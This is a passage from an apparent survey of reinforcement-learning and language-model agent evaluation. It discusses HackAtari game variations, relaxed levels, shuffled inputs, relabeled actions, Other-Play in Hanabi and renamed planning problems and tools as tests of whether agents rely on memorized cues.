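*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to many games. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the researchers changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory while they ran. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. Most are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

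In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle stays at nearly the same height as the ball. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. To test this, the program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is moving toward the agent, overwrites the opponent's position with its previous value so that the opponent stands still. The ball behaves as before, so a player who watches it needs no other information.

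The main comparison covered six learning algorithms. Their agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and the researchers froze them before testing. The appendix lists 32 variations of 17 games, although one passage in the main text gives 30. The table shows some of the scores before and after the change for two of the algorithms (PPO and IMPALA), people and random play. Each agent's score is the average of the middle half of its episode scores, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad episodes.

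| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 | −20.6 → −20.6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 71 → 8 |
| Boxing, player colored red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 | 1.5 → 1.1 |
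| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 | 1.3 → 1.0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 | 138 → 126 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 | 13 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 244 → 202 |

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, all the agents except IMPALA went from winning to losing heavily when the opponent stood still. Training with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's own moves, did not prevent this because it leaves the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball in place.

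The effect of recoloring depended on the object. In Breakout, the PPO agent scored 391 in the original game and 413 when all the blocks were red, but 4 when the paddle and the ball were red. These agents receive the screen in grayscale, so a color change alters only the brightness in their input. In Space Invaders, a DQN agent's score dropped from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved by one pixel and to 475 when they moved by three.

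### Measuring the loss

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play. Let M and M′ be the agent's scores on the original game and the variation, and R and R′ the scores of random play on each. The relative change is

$$
\frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}.
$$

DQN's score in Pong dropped from 19 to −15, which by this measure is (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, a loss of 86 percent. IMPALA lost 10 percent on the same change.

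The random-play score matters because changing a game can change how easy it is to score by accident. In Bowling, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 when the researchers moved the pins to the top of the lane. But random play scores 90 with the pins there, so the formula counts IMPALA's result as a large loss. IMPALA was the most resilient of the six methods, but it lost more than half of its performance in ten of the fifteen games, including Bowling.

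The paper attributes IMPALA's relative strength partly to its larger network and concludes that network design matters more than the learning algorithm. The evidence for this is weak because the paper describes the other agents' networks inconsistently. According to the main text, every method except IMPALA used the same small network, but the appendix lists the PPO agents, which had some of the largest losses, as using an IMPALA-type network.

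### People as the control group

A drop in score could mean that the new version is harder, so the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. Participants practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test, then played the variation for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing actively or reported technical problems. The appendix gives 128 participants in the final data, while a passage in the main text mentions 134.

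People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, in 11 of them by a wide margin. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, they doubled their score when the cars were stopped. Agents trained with four of the six algorithms had scored between 27 and 34 on the original but got almost no chickens across in the variation. They had evidently learned a way of crossing that worked only with moving cars.

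This control is useful because it tests the assumption that the variation is no harder than the original, but it has three weaknesses. Participants always played the original first, so part of their improvement may be practice. They also kept learning during the 15 minutes on the variation, whereas the agents could no longer change. Finally, some games had as few as eight participants, which leaves wide margins of error.

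In some games the participants were also poor players. In Boxing they scored −2.8 on the original, where random play scored 1.5, and −0.9 on the variation, where random play scored 1.1. By the formula, this is a 53 percent improvement. In Pong, people scored −12 against the opponent that stood still, barely better than the −15 of the PPO agents that had supposedly broken down. The difference is clearer when each player is compared with its own earlier score. PPO had beaten the original opponent by 18 points on average but could no longer win when the opponent stood still.

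People also bring a lifetime of experience to these games. Someone who sees a row of parked cars knows that they won't move, but an agent that has only ever seen moving cars has no basis for knowing this. People's success shows that the variation is easy for a player with ordinary knowledge, but not that the agents' training contained enough information to handle it.

### Two games that did not become easier

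In Ms. Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, people's scores above random play fell by 37 percent on a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired, since most had already got slightly worse between practice and the first test. They also suggest that some had learned a safe route through the original maze that failed in the new one. If so, those people had relied on something specific to the original game, as the agents are said to do. IMPALA lost 87 percent on the same change, but a new maze is a new level, so this result belongs with the tests on held-out levels.

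In Bank Heist, the variation adds two police cars that constantly chase the player and gives a larger reward for each robbery. People who could escape the police scored higher than before, others scored lower, and the average human score fell slightly. All the agents scored 0, which shows that they could not cope with being chased, but not that they had relied on a shortcut in the original game.

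The paper still counts all 15 variations as simplifications. The argument from simplification is stronger for the other 13, and their results are already clear enough.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Some agents get a description of the objects on the screen, such as their positions and sizes, instead of the full image. One group in the study trained on a mask that shows only where the objects are. Color changes hardly affected these agents, as expected, since the mask leaves out color. In Boxing, they scored 96 whether or not the player was red, and in River Raid, a shooting game, they scored 7,958 with the original colors and 7,850 with new ones. The PPO agents that saw the full image fell from 16,186 to 368 with the same change in River Raid, which is below random play.

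The agents with object masks scored lower, however, when the changes affected how the game works. They got 33 chickens across the road in the original Freeway and none when the cars were stopped. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes, their score fell from 290 to 4 when the floes stayed still. In Pong, they kept 12 of their 19 points when the opponent stood still.

SCoBots, another group of agents, choose their actions with decision trees over properties of the objects. They lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 variations, the best result in this comparison, but still had large losses on most gameplay changes. Removing color from the input removes one kind of shortcut, but an agent can still depend on how the cars usually move, because the positions contain that information.

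### Why an easier version is a stronger test

When an agent fails on a harder version of a task, the cause is unclear. The agent may have relied on a shortcut, or the new version may be impossible or beyond any agent with the same training. Testing on an easier version removes most of this ambiguity, and for some changes one can prove without a control group that the new version is easier.

Suppose a tester removes a saw from a CoinRun level and leaves everything else as it was. Every way of playing that took the coin before still takes it, because nothing that used to be safe has become dangerous. Call such a change a *relaxation*. Write V^π(s) for the probability that policy π succeeds on the original level s, V*(s) for the best possible probability, and s′ for the relaxed level. Then

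$$
V^{*}(s') \;\ge\; V^{*}(s) \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(s),
$$

and subtracting V^π(s′) from both ends gives

$$
V^{*}(s') - V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(s').
$$

The left-hand side is how far the agent falls short of the best possible play on the easier level, and the right-hand side is the measured drop in success. If the agent succeeds in 90 percent of attempts with the saw and 40 percent without it, it falls at least 50 points short of the best possible play without the saw. If a change makes the level harder, V*(s′) may be anywhere below V*(s), so the drop does not give a minimum shortfall.

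This yields a metamorphic relation for learned policies: an agent that succeeds on a level should succeed at least as often on a relaxed version of it. The tester doesn't need to know the best way to play, or even whether a randomly generated level is solvable, because the agent's success on the original proves that it is. Unlike the test with swapped buttons, this one is also fair to an agent that doesn't notice the change, since an agent that played as if the saw were still there would get the coin.

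Few of the HackAtari variations meet this strict condition. In Freeway, a stopped car may block a path that used to be free at the right moment. In Kangaroo, removing the enemies also removes the points for punching them. Blüml and colleagues note that agents concentrate on fighting instead of reaching the young kangaroo. Training had rewarded them for this, so their score of 0 shows that they had learned a narrow skill and is harder to attribute to a misread cue. In such cases, the evidence that the game became easier comes from human players.

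Even proving that a change is a relaxation doesn't explain why an agent fails. A level without its saw looks different from the training levels, so a neural network can respond badly because the picture is unfamiliar, even if it never depended on the saw as a cue. Maps that highlight the parts of an image that influence a network may not reveal the cause either. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play, but tests with an altered opponent showed that the agents were wrongly relying on the opponent's paddle.

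In the `billing` project, one relaxation adds the name of the faulty file to the task description. The files stay the same, so any series of commands that repaired the project before still repairs it. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs with the vague description and in 3 of 10 with the precise one, its procedure has a fault, which can be detected without a reference solution. However, success on the easier version doesn't show that the agent worked out the repair, because an agent that has memorized the published correction will write it with either description.

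## Shuffled observations and relabeled actions

The altered versions of CoinRun and the Atari games changed what was on the screen, but every input still reached the agent through its usual channel and every button kept its effect. Other researchers gave an agent the same numbers in a different order, or assigned the same effects to different buttons. Such a change leaves the environment isomorphic to the original, but as the two-button example showed, an agent may fail solely because it can't find out what has moved. Several groups therefore built agents that can work out the new arrangement.

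### Inputs in any order

In one version of the pole-balancing task, the agent must swing the pole up and keep it upright. At each step it receives five numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the speed at which the angle changes. An ordinary network has separate weights for each of the five slots, so a velocity that arrives in the position slot gets the wrong weights. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, trained such a network. Over 1,000 test episodes, it averaged 593 with the numbers in their usual order and 38 when they were shuffled.

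Tang and Ha's alternative feeds each number into its own copy of one small network. All copies have the same parameters, and nothing tells a copy which number it is receiving. From the history of its number and the agent's previous action, copy i computes a key k_i, a vector that describes what kind of signal this seems to be. It passes on the number itself as the value v_i. The layer also holds a fixed set of query vectors q_j, 16 of them in this task. Leaving out some scaling factors, the output for query j is

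$$
m_j = \sum_{i} \sigma(q_j \cdot k_i)\, v_i ,
$$

where σ squashes the match between query and key into a limited range. This is a form of *attention*, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text.

Suppose three inputs have the values 2, 5 and 1, and one query gives them the weights 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The output is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If the inputs arrive in the order 1, 2, 5, the weights move with them and the sum is still 1.9. The rest of the policy receives only these sums, so the order of the inputs does not affect it.

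The keys keep the sum from mixing up the angle and the velocity. A copy can identify its signal from how the signal changes over time and responds to the agent's pushes. The previous action matters most for something like a legged robot, where many joint readings have the same range and change in similar patterns. A copy can then identify its reading from the commands that affect that reading.

The new agent scored 472 with its inputs in the usual order and 471 with them shuffled. Tang and Ha attribute its lower score on the original task to the time it needs in each episode to identify its inputs. They then reshuffled the inputs repeatedly during an episode, on this task and three others: a simulated walking robot, the video game Pong and a car-racing game. For the two video games, they cut the screen into small square patches and shuffled those. The table gives average scores.

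| Inputs reshuffled | Pole | Walking robot | Pong | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never during the episode | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |
| Every 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| Every 200 steps | 318 | 2,493 | −2 | 774 |
| Every 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| Every 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |

On the pole and robot tasks, each copy has a memory, and after a reshuffle it presumably holds the history of a signal it no longer receives. That explains why frequent reshuffling lowers scores there. The Pong agent uses only the last four frames, so its drop from a perfect score of 21 to −20 is harder to explain.

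These results reveal little about memorization. Because the layer's output is provably the same for every input order, the score of 471 on shuffled inputs confirms that the layer works as designed. A policy that had memorized its training episodes would be just as unaffected by shuffling if it sat behind the same layer. The ordinary network's fall to 38 does not show memorization either. Each episode starts from a widely varying position and speed, so the network can hardly have scored 593 by replaying stored moves. It had learned to balance the pole but relied on receiving its inputs in a fixed order.

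The layer also helped the agent handle new backgrounds, which its design doesn't guarantee. Tang and Ha trained a car-racing agent with the layer on one background and tested it on four others. It scored 801 in training and 646, 503, 661 and 171 on the new backgrounds. An earlier agent without the layer fell from 901 to below zero on all four. Adding the random layer of Lee and colleagues to that earlier agent gave 885 in training and −51, 709, 656 and 122 on the new backgrounds. Tang and Ha suspect that an agent that has to make sense of a scrambled picture learns to discard the irrelevant parts.

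Their method doesn't extend to shuffled actions, however. An agent can recognize an input by watching it, but it needs feedback from the environment after pressing a button to learn what the button does.

### Finding out what each action does

*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that use feedback on their actions. Meta reinforcement learning trains a network in many environments so that it learns how to learn. The network receives its previous action and reward along with each observation, and it keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Its parameters stay fixed during the test, so any learning takes place in the memory.

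Such a network can still overfit to particular actions. Kirsch and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with two arms, the first of which pays much more in nearly all training environments. The network learns to pull the first arm whatever rewards it receives. This is the best policy for the training environments, but the network has not learned to use rewards to find the better arm.

In an ordinary network, each connection between an input and an output is a single number. Their remedy, SymLA, replaces that number with a tiny recurrent network that has its own memory. All of these tiny networks share one set of parameters, and their memories start at random values, so nothing in the design distinguishes the first arm from the second. The agent can tell the arms apart only by the rewards they bring.

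The researchers trained SymLA and a standard recurrent network on three simple control tasks with observations and actions in their original order, and the two did about equally well. When the researchers then tested them with both observations and actions shuffled, SymLA performed as well as before, while the standard network failed.

Another test used a grid with a heart worth 1 and a trap worth −1, placed at random in each episode. The standard network collected hearts from the start, while SymLA began near zero and improved as it learned which object to collect. When Kirsch and colleagues swapped the two rewards, SymLA again learned which object to collect, but the standard network kept collecting the wrong one. Because the objects' positions changed between episodes, the standard network had not memorized a layout. It had learned to collect hearts, which gave it an advantage over SymLA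 only until the swap.

An agent with built-in symmetry can still overfit in other ways. After training only on two-armed bandits, SymLA learned a specialized solution that worked poorly on bandits with more arms.

Researchers now usually call this ability *in-context reinforcement learning*. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), an agent does this when it uses its interaction history, with its parameters fixed, to infer the task's hidden structure and choose better actions. Conditioning on a prompt is not enough, because the context has to contain evidence that changes later decisions.

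Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) applied this to new and relabeled actions in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*. They started from Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on complete records of other agents learning tasks. The transformer predicts the next action from several episodes of history, so it reproduces the agents' gradual improvement as well as their final skill.

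One of their environments, Darkroom, is a grid with a hidden goal cell. The agent sees only its own coordinates and earns a reward of 1 if it passes through the goal. Each action is a sequence of three moves, each of which can be up, down, left, right or staying put, so there are 5³ = 125 actions. The researchers used 50 of them for training and kept the other 75 for testing.

The original model has one output for each numbered action, and its success dropped when the researchers permuted the numbers. The model could have worked out the permutation from the history in its context, but it did not use that history well enough. Training on records with permuted actions slightly lowered the score. Sinii and colleagues concluded that the model has to be designed so that it does not depend on the order of the actions.

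Their own model, Headless-AD, receives no action numbers. Before a test, the program draws a random vector for each available action as its code. The model's input is the list of codes followed by its history, which gives the coordinates, the code of the action taken and the reward at each step. The model outputs a vector, and the program picks an action whose code resembles it. The program draws new codes at every training step, so a code has no fixed meaning, and the model has to learn what each one does from what followed it. If the agent was at (3, 4), chose a certain code and is now at (3, 6), that code moved it two cells along the second axis.

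The model's success rate in Darkroom was 0.87, averaged over all the action sets, including one with all 125 actions. It tried about 57 different actions per test. The list of codes matters most when the agent has little time. Removing the list lowered the score on slot machines with 50 arms from 1.02 to 0.55, where 0 matches random play and 1 matches a standard algorithm. In Darkroom, where the agent encounters most actions over many episodes, removing it lowered success only from 0.87 to 0.83.

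Darkroom's new actions overlap with the training actions, since many three-move sequences end in the same cell. Sinii and colleagues therefore also trained a model on actions that move the agent by 0, 1 or 3 cells and tested it on actions that move it by 2. Its success rate fell slightly but stayed far above that of random play. They also warn that an agent that learns by trial and error may do harm before it learns that an action is harmful. A renamed command that deletes files poses this problem.

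An agent can avoid some of this risk if it first sees recordings of each action's effects. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind but notes that it needs many recordings, which can be expensive. Recent agents that adapt in context handle unfamiliar tasks better than early ones did, but *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reason as an open problem.

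More recent work on robots shows that relabeling training data can make performance worse. A robot's controller turns commands into motor forces, and controllers differ in how they respond to the same command. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) reports that relabeling the training actions to cover more controllers, with no other change, lowered the success rate from 0.24 to 0.15, because the same input now came with conflicting actions. Adding a record of the robot's interactions raised the rate to 0.47, and a text description added another 0.03. A record of movement through empty air, which doesn't reveal how the controller responds to resistance, gave a success rate of only 0.30 regardless of its length, while a short record of contact with objects gave 0.50.

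### Partners with different conventions

Relabeling during training worked much better in research on cooperation, where the problem is that two agents have labeled the same things differently. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and both earn a point if they choose the same one. If the levers all look alike, each can only guess, and the expected reward is 0.1. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1, two strangers who both pick it earn 0.9, while two who guess among the other nine earn 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. An agent that trains with a copy of itself would never choose the 0.9 lever, because the two copies can settle on a particular one of the nine and always earn 1.

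Hu and colleagues studied this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build a five-card stack in each of five colors, for a maximum score of 25. They see their partners' cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about color or rank. Three mistakes end the game. The rules treat all five colors alike, so relabeling the colors in any of the 5! = 120 possible ways leaves the game unchanged, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) points out.

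In *self-play*, the usual training method, an agent plays with itself and can give a hint any secret meaning. One agent hinted at the fifth color to mean that the partner should discard the first card. A partner from a separate training run understood the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Write J(π¹, π²) for the expected score when the first player uses policy π¹ and the second uses π². Self-play maximizes this score directly. Other-Play instead maximizes

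$$
\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big) \,\right],
$$

where Φ is the set of relabelings that leave the game unchanged and φ(π²) is the partner's policy with its colors exchanged according to φ.

At the start of every training episode, the program shuffles the color labels separately for each of the two players. One player's red may be the other's green in one game and blue in the next. If a player uses a red hint to mean "play your first card", the partner can't tell which hint carries that meaning, so the convention no longer helps and training removes it. A convention that treats all colors alike, such as "a color hint means keep this card", still works however the colors are shuffled.

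The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random seed and the network, and had each pair play 10,000 games. In two of the four methods, the agents were also trained to predict which of their cards were safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
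| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when an agent plays with a copy of itself. With other partners, combining card prediction with Other-Play worked best. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards.

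Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on a specific color. The worst partner in the second group used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card". With larger networks, agents trained by plain Other-Play also developed more varied strategies and cooperated less well.

The self-play agents had not memorized particular games, since they scored about 24 when playing with themselves over thousands of different deals. Testing them on new deals would therefore not reveal their fault. Neither would renaming the colors for both players at once, because Hu and colleagues prove that applying the same relabeling to both policies leaves the expected score unchanged. The fault appears only when a tester relabels one player and not the other, or pairs agents from separate training runs.

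Twenty members of a board-game club also played with two of the agents. They scored 15.75 on average with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. When the deck was the same, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in 2. The sample is small, but the result suggests that conventions without arbitrary labels are also easier for people to follow.

Other-Play needs a list of the relabelings that leave the game unchanged. This is easy for Hanabi's colors, but finding such symmetries in general is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They reached competitive scores without the list by training agents at a series of levels simultaneously. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns a set of transformations broader than relabelings.

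The Hanabi agents benefited from relabeling during training because a good policy exists that doesn't depend on the labels. In Darkroom and on the robots, the agent needs to know which action has which effect, so relabeled training data can help only if the agent's input contains that information and the model can use it.

### Prior knowledge without memorization

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed the familiar look of a game's objects and measured how this affected people's play. In their platform game, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, rewards and shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version. Participants were not told the goal, and each could complete only one game.

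| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders are plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is textured and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

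In the version with misleading looks, enemies and spikes appeared as coins and ice cream, and the key and door appeared as spikes and enemies. This version was harder than one in which the objects' looks had no meaning. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when the objects were plain blocks.

All the participants were playing the game for the first time, so none of them could have memorized it. The increase from 1.8 to 20 minutes therefore measures how much they relied on what they already knew about keys, ladders and spikes. An evaluator who saw only the two numbers might mistake the increase for evidence of memorization.

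The researchers also checked whether the altered versions were simply harder to see. The full game was too difficult for a learning agent, so they trained one from scratch on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the platforms made no significant difference to how long it took to learn. The agent started without knowledge of things like ladders, so these changes took nothing away from it. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked similar, which the researchers attribute to the assumptions built into its convolutional network. The results are averages over five successful training runs and leave out any that failed.

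Many participants said they could finish the version with all cues hidden only by memorizing it. Nothing on the screen suggested what to do, so they had to die at a spot and remember it. Removing meaning from a task can thus shift the advantage from general knowledge toward memory of the instance, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test for memorization this way. Many people also gave up, and the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing, so the people who finished may not be typical.

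Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What a drop after relabeling shows

The two-button result extends to any number of buttons for a frozen agent that has no memory and gets no information about the new labels. If one of n identical buttons is correct and the tester reassigns the effects at random, every policy scores 1/n on average. With four buttons, an agent that originally scored 0.9 loses 0.65 on average, and one that scored 0.4 loses 0.15. For a given number of buttons, the average drop depends only on the original score, so it provides no information about how the agent achieved that score.

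For an agent that can adapt, the score over time is more useful than a single overall score. A drop that disappears after a few attempts is expected, because the agent has to find out which label does what. If the tester has checked that the history contains the necessary evidence, a lasting drop shows that the agent did not explore enough or did not use what it found. Such an agent relies on the old labels, like the standard network that kept collecting the wrong object. It may still have learned a general skill for using those labels.

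Testers can also check whether an apparent recovery comes from the agent's history. *VLRLA* (2026) reports such a control for a robot agent that improves over repeated attempts without changing its parameters. The agent's success stayed near zero when the researchers erased its history. When they instead showed it only the record of its first attempt every time, success rose once and then stayed flat.

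An agent that receives the new labels has the information it needs, but its behavior may still change for reasons other than memory of the task. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models a small game with complete written rules. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself. Bob's guess earns 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Without an agreed meaning for the light, the sensible choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5.

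The researchers asked each model for its move 100 times. They then renamed the signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", and separately translated the whole description into German. The models' choices changed even though the payoffs stayed the same. With the colored lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed it less often. Since renaming moved some models toward the best choice, losing a memorized answer can't be the general explanation. Newer models show no clear trend. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

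Sensitivity to names can help. In another of the games, models that wrote strategies as code coordinated almost perfectly by matching letters to numbers in alphabetical order, while traditional algorithms chose a safe option with a lower reward. Other-Play assumes that labels mean nothing to either partner, but language models share many associations with words. These associations are unreliable. Alphabetical order puts "cat" before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Hayler and colleagues also offered a choice between a lever with a slightly higher reward, 1.01, and one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

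Planning problems with disguised action names put a language model in a similar position, because the prompt gives the rules but the names no longer have their usual meanings. If the model's success drops, it may have memorized solutions under the familiar names, or it may plan better when the names mean something, as Dubey's participants played better when a key looked like a key. Renaming the actions in a problem written after the model was trained could help distinguish these explanations, because the model can't have memorized a solution to that problem.

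## Language-model agents in renamed and newly generated software environments

Researchers have made similar changes to the environments of language-model agents. They have renamed tools and functions, reworded requests, rewritten code without changing what it does, and collected tasks newer than the models. But they seldom know which tasks were in a model's training data, so they have to infer memorization from the pattern of successes and failures.

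### Planning problems with disguised names

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in automated planning. A robot hand moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a goal, and the prompt states the rules in a formal language. For instance, the hand can stack block A on block B only if it is holding A and nothing is on B. Afterward, A is on B and the hand is empty.

PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Valmeekam and colleagues built in 2023, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld that keeps these rules but changes the words. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a similar dataset, which replaces some names with neutral or deceptive words and uses the same replacements throughout. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) renames the relation `on` to `pred7` and the action `stack` to `act3`, and its prompt doesn't mention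 the renaming.

The ordinary and disguised problems are isomorphic, so swapping the names turns a plan for one into a plan for the other. The test is fair because the prompt states what each disguised action does. A classical planner searches for a plan by applying the rules mechanically, without using the meanings of the names. Its results should stay about the same, so it can serve as a control for whether the disguise makes the search itself harder.

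*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) replaced every name in eight planning domains with random strings. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary tasks and none of the renamed ones. The model probably relied on the usual meanings of words like "stack", as people playing a video game rely on the look of keys and ladders. Memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation, because programs can generate such tasks in any number and size. Random strings also make the tasks harder because one miscopied character invalidates the plan. Short names such as `act3` reduce this problem.

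Newer models plan much better than earlier ones when the names are ordinary. In two of the eight domains, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all matched or beat every classical planner. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites results in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, a strong classical planner, and solved Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Their valid plans across domains ran to as many as 1,194 steps. Early claims that language models can't solve such puzzles are out of date, but these results don't show how much the models depend on the names.

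### Renamed tools

An agent reads a tool's name, description and list of arguments before calling it, so it can still use the description to work out what a renamed tool does. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tested small models with several kinds of altered names. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the names of 15 tools with `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept the descriptions and arguments. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

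| Source | Model | New names | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* | Llama 3.1 8B | Reversed or random characters | 58.1 | 31.9 |
| *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* | Llama 3.1 8B | Exchanged among the tools | 58.1 | 48.6 |
| *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* | Gemma 3 4B, trained to follow instructions | Numbered | 100 | 80 |
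| *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* | Gemma 3 4B, without that training | Numbered | 73 | 47 |
| *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* | Qwen 3 4B | Numbered | 100 | 100 |

A model that looked only at names would almost always pick the wrong tool after the names were exchanged, just as the frozen agent presses the wrong button after the wires are swapped. Llama lost less than ten points, so it evidently used the descriptions too. It did worse with meaningless names than with misleading ones. The paper's explanation is that exchanged names still follow real naming patterns. The tested models were small and chose from short lists, and larger models may behave differently.

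The effect of renaming also depends on what else the agent can read. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), agents had to call functions with names such as `func_12` and uninformative argument names. Success dropped by only 3 percent in a collection of 1,200 functions with detailed descriptions, but it fell to nearly zero in two other collections with much more generic tools. There, the original names had evidently supplied information that the descriptions didn't make clear. As with hidden gravity, the agents lacked information they needed, so the drop doesn't show that they had memorized anything.

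A milder change rewords the tool names but keeps their meaning. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyze satellite images, replaces the first word of each tool name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. An agent that understands the names should perform about as well as before, so a drop in performance would point more clearly to reliance on the exact strings. The tester still has to check that each synonym keeps the meaning. For example, *EO-Gym* replaces "zoom" with "widen", which suggests zooming out.

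Other tests change more than the names. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also adds two or three distractors to the tool list, such as `get_rate_forecast` next to the correct `get_rate`. The same call is still correct, but the agent can now take new wrong actions, so the environment is no longer isomorphic to the original. A failure may then mean only that the agent confused two similar tools, as a careless person might.

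### Training that ties an agent to one interface

Developers often train language models further on tool-use tasks, which can make the models depend more on the names they see in training. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, compare two policies an agent might learn. One reads the tool descriptions, and the other relies on a familiar name or on the tool's position in the list. While the interface stays fixed, both make the same calls and earn the same reward. Fixing the coin's position in CoinRun likewise let different policies earn the same reward.

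Tajdini and colleagues found that interface changes not seen in training lowered a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25 percent. They built on a public training recipe with 3,920 tool-use examples and two small models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. They also cite work by Gu and colleagues, in which agents trained on recorded tool use could lose most of their success after small changes to action names. Such an agent can still solve new tasks through the old interface, so a test on held-out tasks with that interface would miss the problem.

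Training on several interfaces helps, but Tajdini and colleagues argue that it may only widen the set of cues the agent relies on. Their method therefore also compares the agent's choices across interfaces. It first replaces all tool names with neutral ones such as `function_01`. It then builds a second version with new identifiers in a new order and adds a slightly worse copy of every tool, such as one whose description calls it deprecated. Because a program makes these changes, the correspondence between tools is known.

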